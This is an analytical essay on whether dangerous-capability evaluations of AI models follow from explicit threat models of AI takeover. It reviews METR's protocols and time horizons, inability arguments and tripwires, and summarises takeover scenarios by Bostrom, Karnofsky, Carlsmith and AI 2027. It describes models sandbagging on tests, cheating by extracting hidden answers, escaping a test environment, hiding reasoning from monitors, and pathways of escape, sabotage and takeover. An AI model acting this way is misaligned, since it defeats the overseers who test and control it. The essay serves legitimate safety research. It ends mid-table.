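# Do dangerous-capability evaluations follow from explicit models of AI takeover?

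## Background: takeover scenarios and tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on the most advanced models, often before release, and several companies have promised to add safeguards or halt if the results are bad enough. One of the harms of concern is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A separate literature describes how a takeover could happen, step by step, but many of the tests come without any argument that they check for the abilities those steps require.

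### Models, agents and loss of control

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines them more narrowly, as models that also differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities. This difference matters because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well.

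A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, acting on websites or handing work to other agents. A model becomes an agent mostly through ordinary software, called scaffolding, which carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it.

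Loss of control is a broader idea than takeover, and some definitions of it are stricter than others. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a week before the hosting company noticed and deleted it, its developer would have lost control in the EU's sense but not in the stricter one, and nothing like a takeover would have occurred.

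*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale by Charlotte Stix and coauthors for classifying loss of control. A "deviation" does little damage and is easy for humans to interrupt. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage but humans can still interrupt it, while "strict" loss of control is both severe and hard to interrupt. A takeover is an extreme case of strict loss of control.

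Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people and institutions rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Humans might also give up control on purpose, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions deliberate decisions to release highly agentic systems. Dangerous-capability evaluations are mainly relevant to active loss of control, because testing one model reveals little about how much a society chooses to delegate to AI.

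### What a test measures

One of the simplest tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is to find a password. In a test like this, the evaluators set up a computer, hide a password among its files and write an instruction telling the agent to find it. The scaffolding sends the model this instruction and a list of the commands it may use. The model replies with some text and a command, perhaps one that lists the folders on the disk. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches its step limit. The agent passes if its answer matches the password.

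The search is a proxy task, a deliberately harmless stand-in for an activity of concern. An agent trying to spread from one computer to another would probably have to look for login details on machines it had entered. Another task was to create a Bitcoin wallet, a small part of what an agent would need to receive money without a bank account. The full evaluation suite, meaning the set of tests that evaluators run together and report as one assessment, had 12 tasks. Kinniment and colleagues ran four agents through it, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

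A pass on the password task shows that the agent has a capability, but leaves open the model's propensity, which is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for the behaviour in question. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a result about propensity. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks that its operators had not authorised more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. A model with the same skill could carry them out much less often.

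Finally, affordances are the access, tools, money or permissions that people give the system so that it doesn't have to obtain them itself. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system deployed with access to cloud computing infrastructure. Unlike a customer-service chatbot, this system has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to them, a severe loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity.

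Affordances complicate any comparison between tests and takeover pathways (published step-by-step accounts of how a takeover could happen). Suppose a pathway includes a step at which AI systems acquire large amounts of computing power. If they start out operating on the internet without authorisation, they need to be able to earn or steal money and pass identity checks. If a company has already put them in charge of its data centres, they need none of these skills for that step. Shevlane and colleagues similarly noted that a user may supply a missing capability, or that a model may outsource it to hired humans or other AI systems. The accuracy of a list of required capabilities therefore depends on its assumptions about what the systems have at the outset.

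Failed tests are harder to interpret than passed ones. A pass shows that a model has the ability, at least under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed in the attempts it had, with one set of prompts and tools. To avoid missing abilities, evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance by rewriting prompts, building better scaffolding, allowing more time or training the model further on similar tasks. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps significantly improved its performance. Earlier tests of its reasoning would have underestimated it, even with sound questions. Kinniment and colleagues caution that further training of the models they tested might yield far more competent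 agents, so the failures they observed do not set a firm upper limit on the risk.

An evaluation can also miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and an evaluator who sees ten failures may conclude that the model lacks the ability. A 5 percent success rate might still be enough for a system that runs in thousands of copies and can retry at will.

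A model may also sandbag, performing below its ability. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after reading that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Ordinary elicitation depends on the model's output reflecting an attempt at the task, which evaluators can no longer take for granted.

### How the tests came about

The idea of a distinct class of tests for catastrophic risks took shape in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, observed that developers already tested models for bias and truthfulness but very rarely for extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the widespread disempowerment of governments and publics. They proposed evaluating both dangerous capabilities, of which they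 listed nine, and "alignment", which in their usage covers propensity.

| Capability | What a model with this capability could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and evade detection once inside |
| Deception | Create false beliefs in people and keep them up; impersonate a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs and get them to act as they otherwise would not |
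| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain and use influence among many others |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or make existing ones more dangerous |
| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and deployment apart; use facts about itself and its surroundings |
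| Self-proliferation | Break out of its environment, earn money, rent computers and run many other AI systems on them |

Shevlane and colleagues called the list non-exhaustive and drew it up with more than takeover in mind. It covers both misuse by humans and misalignment, in which an AI system itself behaves contrary to human intentions. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities and left the question of which combinations were most dangerous to further research. As a working rule, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They listed unknown threat models as one limitation of the approach. A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps and under which conditions, and nobody can be sure of having thought of every one.

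Testing had begun a little earlier. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release and described the work in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), published that March. During these tests, the team used GPT-4 to generate deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The 12-task suite with the password search came out later that year, and in December 2023 the team became an independent nonprofit called METR.

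Google DeepMind followed in March 2024 with a broader suite. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Mary Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and a model's reasoning about itself and its situation. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. All of these scores describe models that are now several generations old. The tests matter today for their design, which later suites inherited.

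Meanwhile, developers began to attach consequences to test results through published policies called safety frameworks. A framework links capability thresholds to particular measures. A threshold is a level of ability at which the company says stronger safeguards or a halt are needed. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had one before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed at the summit to produce them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In the December 2025 edition, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that elicitation, a model's failure on a test proves little about what it can do. Governments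 have since adopted the format. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

### Who tests now, and who writes the pathways

Developers do much of the testing themselves. The UK government has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from its AI Security Institute (AISI). The areas tested include cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and human influence. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Apollo Research, an independent organisation, focuses on deception and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

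METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before deployment. It now also attacks companies' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses, and reviews Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that most real jobs are messier.

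Takeover pathways come from philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, who mostly publish them as essays, reports or scenarios. Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo are among the best known. Some of these writers have also coauthored papers on evaluations. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, coauthored *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Paul Christiano, who sketched a takeover pathway in 2019 and founded the Alignment Research Center, coauthored both that paper and the 12-task study.

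Shared authors do not prove a shared design, however. Uuk and colleagues, who rated 19 recent studies as evidence about loss of control, note that many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to that risk, while most analyses of the risk offer high-level arguments or speculative scenarios with little systematic assessment of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues, discussing policy, also list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. They find it difficult to say how capable a model must be before it is likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory.

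Three questions remain. Which of the capabilities that takeover pathways require do evaluators test, and which do they leave out? How well do the tests measure the capabilities they cover? And where a company has set a threshold at which it must act, why did it choose that threshold?

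## What it means for an evaluation to follow from a threat model

An evaluation follows from a threat model if someone can start from the harm and reason, link by link, to the test, the score that counts as alarming and the response to that score. For takeover, the chain has eight links. Take an invented case, a model that has escaped from its developer and needs somewhere to run:

| Link | In this case |
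|---|---|
| Outcome | AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future |
| Pathway | A model copies itself out of its developer's network, multiplies on rented computers and uses the copies to gain money and power |
| Step | The escaped model rents its first computers |
| Required capability | Passing a hosting company's identity checks without human help |
| Proxy task | Open an account with a mock hosting company that the evaluators run |
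| Score | The share of 100 attempts that end with a working account |
| Threshold | 5 percent, because a model that could try a few hundred times would then get all the accounts it needs |
| Action | The developer keeps the model off the open internet until its monitoring can reliably catch an escape |

Each step from the threat model to the evaluation needs a justification, and one bad justification can invalidate the whole argument. If the escaped model could just as easily hijack badly secured computers, it would not need to pass identity checks, so a model that failed this test might still complete the pathway. A failure is also weak evidence that the model would fail in practice if the mock company's checks are stricter than those of real companies. Whether 5 percent is the right threshold depends on how many attempts the model can make before somebody notices.

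Many tests have a looser connection to a scenario, and some are merely inspired by one. For example, an evaluator might read a story in which an AI system hires a stranger to run an errand, then build a task in which the model has to hire someone. The task may be a good one, but nobody has argued that the takeover in the story would fail without the errand, so a model's failure at the task does not show that the takeover is less feasible.

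In other cases the test comes first and someone maps it to a threat afterwards. Researchers might write a set of programming tasks to track general progress, and a safety team might later use the results as evidence about automated AI research. This reasoning can be sound, but a team can link every test in its suite to a threat pathway and still have no test for most of the steps in those pathways.

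A test may also only correlate with the dangerous ability. If the models that were best at mathematics have so far also been the best hackers, a mathematics score gives some warning about hacking, but only until a new model breaks the pattern. Abilities can diverge widely. In January, a researcher who worked on the time-horizon study wrote for METR (2026) that models' horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Loosely connected tests can still be useful, and whether evaluators should require tests to be derived from a threat model is a separate question.

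### Ruling out a takeover

Whether an evaluation follows from a threat model matters most when an AI model fails it, because the developer may then want to cite the failure as evidence of safety. An AI model that lacks any one of the capabilities a pathway to takeover requires cannot complete that pathway, but it needs only one pathway that works. A suite of evaluations therefore rules out takeover only if it shows, for every pathway, that the AI model lacks at least one required capability.

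Let R₁ to Rₙ be the sets of capabilities that n pathways require, and let A be the set of capabilities that testing has shown the model lacks. The suite rules out takeover if A shares at least one member with each of R₁ to Rₙ.

Here are three simplified pathways to AI takeover. In "escape", a model breaks out of its developer's network and spreads across the internet. In "sabotage", a model working as a researcher at an AI company secretly builds successors that serve its own goals. In "politics", a model with many users wins over officials and voters while hiding its aims.

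| Pathway | Required capabilities |
|---|---|
| Escape | Hacking, self-replication |
| Sabotage | Deception, AI research |
| Politics | Deception, persuasion |

Suppose evaluators test a model for hacking and deception, and it fails both tests. Without hacking skill it can't escape, and without the ability to deceive it can't take the sabotage or politics pathways. The two tests rule out three pathways without anyone measuring the other three capabilities. If the evaluators had instead tested hacking and self-replication, and the model had failed both, each failure would have ruled out escape and left the other pathways open. A press release could still say in either case that the model failed every dangerous-capability test.

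Suppose the next model fails the hacking test but passes the deception test. Escape remains blocked. The evaluators no longer have evidence against sabotage and politics, but they cannot conclude that the model could complete either of them, since it may be a poor researcher and a poor persuader. They need two new tests, one of AI research and one of persuasion. If the model turns out to be good at AI research but unpersuasive, politics is blocked again. Sabotage is not, and no further capability test can block it, because the model has every capability that pathway requires. The developer has to argue against sabotage on other grounds, for instance that the model has no tendency to sabotage its employer or that the company's monitoring would catch it.

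In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the newsletter writer miclchen follows Clymer and colleagues in calling a safety case based on missing abilities an "inability argument" and describing it as the simplest type. Such an argument tends to stop holding as models improve, because they pass more tests and each pass removes evidence that some pathway is blocked.

Even when the argument holds, each finding of inability is uncertain. If evaluators are 95 percent sure of each of two findings, and the errors are independent, they can be about 90 percent sure that both are right (0.95 squared). Overlapping tests can reduce this uncertainty. If the model also failed a test of self-replication, it could escape only if both findings that rule out escape were wrong, which has a 0.25 percent chance under the same assumptions. But errors in testing are often not independent. Poor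 scaffolding or sandbagging can lower every score in a suite, so in the worst case a dozen failures are no more informative than one.

The argument also assumes that the list of pathways is complete. A fourth pathway that required only AI research and persuasion would remain open to a model that could neither hack nor deceive.

Another assumption is that the listed capabilities are required. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate AI research before it could fully automate it. If a large acceleration is enough for the pathway, full automation is not required, and showing that a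 model falls short of it does not rule out the pathway. METR also criticised the staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence, partly for its sample size and partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Finally, the argument assumes that elicitation was adequate and that no human or other AI system will supply what the model lacks.

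### METR's example protocol of March 2024

METR set out most of this chain in March 2024, when it published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause harm by acting autonomously. METR counts a system as autonomous if it can carry out a substantial harmful task from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck, even if it hires or manipulates people along the way. The system does not need goals of its own, since someone who stole its weights could direct it to do the task.

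The protocol linked scores to decisions, such as whether a developer could safely deploy a model or train a larger one, through three ingredients:

- Risk tolerance is the probability of catastrophe that people are willing to accept. METR's example was a limit of 1 percent per company over its lifetime, which might leave less than 0.1 percent for the next few increases in scale. METR did not recommend this figure, and noted that most industries tolerate much less.
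- Threat modelling estimates how likely it is that an agent with a given score could cause a catastrophe. METR pointed to its own unfinished work on what AI systems would need in order to acquire, pay for and maintain their own AI chips at scale. It thought that autonomous AI research might be an even greater concern.
- Adjustment raises the measured score to allow for what may happen later. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights, for example, has to consider how much further training by strangers could improve it.

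To get the score, evaluators sorted tasks into seven levels by the time a human would need. Level 0 held tasks of one to four minutes, and each later level covered tasks about four times as long. Building a convincing phishing site was at level 3. At level 6, the agent had to find a weakness in a network, write a worm to exploit it and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one controller. The evaluators averaged the agent's success rates within each level and added up the seven averages to get a total, L. They then converted L into a horizon in hours:

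H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's example agents had these success rates:

| Level | Human time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.10 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 |

The rates add up to L = 3.34. The horizon is 4^3.34, or about 102.5 minutes (1.7 hours), which matches METR's figure. Each additional point of L multiplies the horizon by four.

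Some of the scoring rules came directly from the threat model. METR used average success rates because most of its tasks were routine steps that an agent would have to chain together to gather resources and resist shutdown. An agent with a 10 percent success rate on each task has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row. Even at 90 percent, it would complete 24 in a row only about 8 percent of the time. METR said it would probably use a different rule for a task like building a biological weapon, where a single success among many attempts could be a disaster.

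The single score also hid uneven performance. Another of METR's example agents completed only 70 percent of level 1 tasks but 20 percent of level 6 tasks. Its horizon was 2.8 hours, and METR advised treating such a profile as a red flag and the total as misleading. METR also acknowledged that an extraordinarily persuasive model with poor computer skills could be very dangerous without reaching any threshold in the suite. A low horizon is therefore evidence against pathways that depend on long stretches of computer work, but not against all pathways. METR started with these tests because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to have fairly general abilities.

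METR gave only one number connecting the score with risk. It thought that if a model's horizon was below one hour, none of the decisions in question, including a fourfold increase in scale, was likely to carry more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. An agent that completed every task up to about an hour and nothing longer would have a horizon of 64 minutes (L = 3), almost exactly at this cutoff. METR called the bound very conservative but gave no calculation for it. For higher scores, it had no mapping "that we feel able to defend". METR thus named every link in the chain but left the threshold for all but weak models to future work.

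### From horizons to threats since 2024

That bound soon stopped being useful. In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. By then METR had changed how it calculated the horizon. It fitted a curve to success rates on 170 tasks and used the curve to find the task length at which the model succeeded half the time. METR now needed a new argument that the risk was low, although a horizon above an hour did not show that the risk was above 0.1 percent.

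The new argument relied on two precursors to takeover. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise sets off rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capabilities. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and maintain the resources to operate independently of humans and evade attempts to shut them down. METR judged that if AI systems lacked the capabilities for both, the overall risk of takeover was probably low. This argument works by ruling out two precursors instead of a full list of pathways. METR conceded that other paths might exist, and named sabotage inside AI companies as one. It did not assess sabotage in general, partly because it had trouble deciding which kinds to include.

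METR then asked how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. A deliberately aggressive projection of past trends gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. Agents at that level would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it.

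For research automation, METR argued from the threat to the capability it would require. Reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than 10 percent of the time needed to write it by hand, at least in some areas, so a tenfold acceleration would require almost complete automation with very little oversight. METR considered this unlikely in agents that still failed so often. Its argument about rogue replication was qualitative. An agent that had to hide from police and fraud investigators would need to be reliable at much more complex operations than those in the tests, and agents generally did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some had solved hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

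The 20-hour figure came from the forecast, not from the threat models. METR explained why it considered that level insufficient for either precursor, but did not work out the horizon at which either would become possible. The assessment also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that OpenAI had shared any techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance.

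A mapping from horizon to threat would be hard to produce even with more effort. In January 2026, the time-horizon author writing for METR warned that an AI's 50 percent horizon does not mean people can hand over tasks of that length. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. Converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require richer data, such as screen recordings, on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

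By June 2026 the score had become unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it was mostly correlational.

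METR's more recent proposals rely less on a capability score. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying three things inside AI companies: incidents of misbehaviour and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is accelerating capability growth. METR also continues to test models' autonomous capabilities. The first two proposals concern propensity and opportunity, which are the remaining grounds on which a developer can argue that a model is safe once it has the abilities a pathway requires.

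### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Models may therefore eventually pass every test that evaluators have. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed a way to prepare for this. Karnofsky wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He uses "tripwire" to mean much the same as "capability threshold". AI companies had already published several such thresholds without explaining how they chose them. Karnofsky did not blame them, since thorough research could have taken years.

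He wanted each tripwire to meet five criteria. It should belong to a plausible threat model, call for safeguards that are difficult to put in place, and be specific enough to guide the design of a test. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage, even after society responds, should be very high, which he put at a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might fail this last criterion, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents.

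This process produced six candidates: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyberattacks, one on persuasion and one on AI research. A model would meet the AI research candidate if it could do all the work of the main research teams at a leading AI company at a similar cost, or if it dramatically accelerated progress compared with 2022–2024. Karnofsky discussed AI systems with dangerous goals of their own mainly under this candidate. He listed planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only as possible additions.

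He paired the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could, in principle, run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, but evaluators can use it to design cheaper ones. They can look for something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval, such as answering questions about the relevant biology, and test that first. A model that fails the cheaper test would probably fail the limit eval too, so evaluators give harder tests only to models that pass.

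A model that passes the limit evaluation may still lack the tripwire capability, because success in a controlled setting does not guarantee success in the world. But no practical test could at that point show that the model lacks it. Karnofsky argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly without waiting for certainty.

His tripwires are only partly derived from threat models, as he made clear. He based them on conversations with company teams, government institutes and subject experts, and on rough estimates of damage. No one had published an in-depth threat model to support any of them. Limit evaluations also suit some threats better than others. Evaluators can recruit amateurs and give them a harmless pathogen, but they cannot stage a takeover, which would involve many steps and responses from governments and companies.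 Any test could cover only a small part of it.

### Measuring the difference a model makes

A model might pass a demanding test and still add little to what people can already do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, therefore focuses on marginal risk, the additional risk that a model creates compared with the tools an actor already has. Musheno pictures a gate at the height where a particular harm becomes feasible and a ladder that the actor has partly built from money, expertise, materials and access. AI can add some of the missing rungs. An evaluation should establish:

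1. which harmful outcome it concerns, and at what point that outcome becomes feasible
2. who the actor is and what they already have
3. which bottleneck the model removes or weakens
4. how much this changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise needed
5. which human interventions and physical constraints remain
6. whether the same capability could also strengthen defences

Two studies that Musheno cites show why the remaining constraints matter. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the physical work in a laboratory, and access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it. An evaluator who tested only written protocols might have mistaken a large effect on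 that step for a large effect on the outcome.

These questions work best when a human is using the model, because evaluators can compare people who have it with people who don't. In a takeover the AI system is itself the actor, so there is no comparison group. Musheno allows for this case and discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. For such a system, the second question becomes which affordances its developer has already supplied.

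## What published takeover pathways require

Published takeover stories often include abilities that their endings do not depend on. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), for example, an AI system tricks the United States and China into a war even though it expects to win without one. Skill at provoking wars is therefore not a capability that this takeover requires.

### Superintelligence or sheer numbers

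The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic pathway in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can do a little of the work of improving itself. In the second phase, the system becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and each improvement helps it make the next, until it is far more intelligent than any human. It then secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and, if its developers have confined it, escapes by hacking or by persuading someone to release it. The last phase starts when the system is strong enough to act openly, and might begin with an attack using weapons it has invented.

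Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help a system on this pathway: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system with only the first could use it to acquire the other five, so a model that fails a hacking test and persuades poorly could still be at the start of the pathway.

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that a takeover does not require superintelligence. He imagined AI systems that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age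 population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. The number of copies depends heavily on how much more computing power training takes than running. If each copy had to reason for ten times as long, the same computers would support only tens of millions.

In Karnofsky's scenario, even a large number of AI copies need somewhere safe from shutdown, because people could otherwise switch off their servers. He calls this place an "AI headquarters" and describes several ways to get one. The AI systems might recruit human allies to rent property and servers. They might find security holes at the company running them and make it look as if they were still doing their jobs. If armed forces had already put them in charge of drones, they might defend territory or strike a deal with a government. Any one of these would be enough, so neither hacking nor persuasion is strictly required.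 The copies do have to coordinate, and to behave as people expect until they are strong enough to win. Karnofsky assumed that they would want to defeat humans and set aside the question of why.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, described the conditions for a takeover without telling a story. His talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), summarises a longer report about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they have "strategic awareness", meaning that their plans reflect a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would allow them to do. The report has six premises, each with a probability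 that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% |
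| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 percent. Only the first premise is mainly about what AI systems can do. The fifth depends as much on the people trying to stop a system as on the system's skill. The others concern incentives, training, behaviour and values, so even perfect capability tests would settle only a small part of the argument.

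This pathway also allows any of several skills to give a system power. Every system on it needs planning ability and strategic awareness, but a model that cannot persuade anyone might still gain power through engineering. Evaluators could rule out the pathway with little work by showing that a model cannot plan. If it can plan, they have to test all the other skills.

### Control that people hand over

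*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. That is the output of about 1.5 million programmers, a tiny fraction of Karnofsky's workforce. This makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times faster, because programming is not the only bottleneck.

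Lifland described the rest of the story in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The AI systems take over all the research and become superintelligent about a year after they automate programming, and they develop their own goals along the way. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging alignment research, an employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one of the two endings, it votes to continue, with China only months behind. The AI systems then give their successors the same goals. The company and the government adopt these successors widely because they are so capable, and from 2028 the successors build robots that build more robots. The United States and China agree to defuse their rivalry by merging their AI systems, without realising that both are misaligned. By 2030 people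 have little power beyond formal approval, and the systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

People carry out many of the steps on this pathway. OpenBrain runs the copies, so no model has to break out and replicate. Companies and governments supply the money, computers and authority. Chinese spies steal the weights of an earlier model, using an insider's login details to copy about 4 percent of the file from each of some 25 servers. The AI systems have to automate AI research, hide their aims from their overseers, pass those aims on and become self-sufficient. Lifland says they are "not in a rush" and wait until they could survive without people. By then, he thinks, the outcome is overdetermined, and the weapon is just the mechanism the team chose to write down.

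The more closely people can monitor a model, the better it has to be at deception. Agent-3 no longer has to write out its reasoning in English and can think in long lists of numbers that humans cannot easily read. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more optimistic. A score on a deception test therefore means little without a description of the monitoring the model had to fool.

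### Control that AI systems take

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's variant of the scenario, starts from a model that can copy itself across the internet without human help. In mid-2026 someone publishes the weights of such a model. Some people run it carelessly, and others release it on purpose, often giving it cryptocurrency to start with. By November about 100,000 copies are running beyond anyone's control. About 70 percent earn money, 20 percent conduct cyberwarfare for states, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent are trying to cause destruction.

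These systems have to pay for computers and avoid deletion. When governments order cloud companies to check their customers' identities, the rogue systems get around the checks by hacking, stealing or inventing identities, or getting people to help through payment, persuasion or threats. They hack about as well as a human professional, which is enough to survive but not to do much more, and most of their attacks on power grids and ports fail. They also lack the computing power to improve themselves significantly.

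Even a million such copies do not take over in this scenario. Self-replication leads to a loss of control, but the systems would need another source of power, such as AI research, to take over. The balance of power changes only when Agent-4, OpenBrain's most advanced model, escapes in October 2027 and starts building a stronger successor. That story ends in a treaty that gives the successor territory in space.

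Clymer combines escape with most of the other methods. His AI system, U3, belongs to a company called OpenEye.

| Step | What happens | Abilities used |
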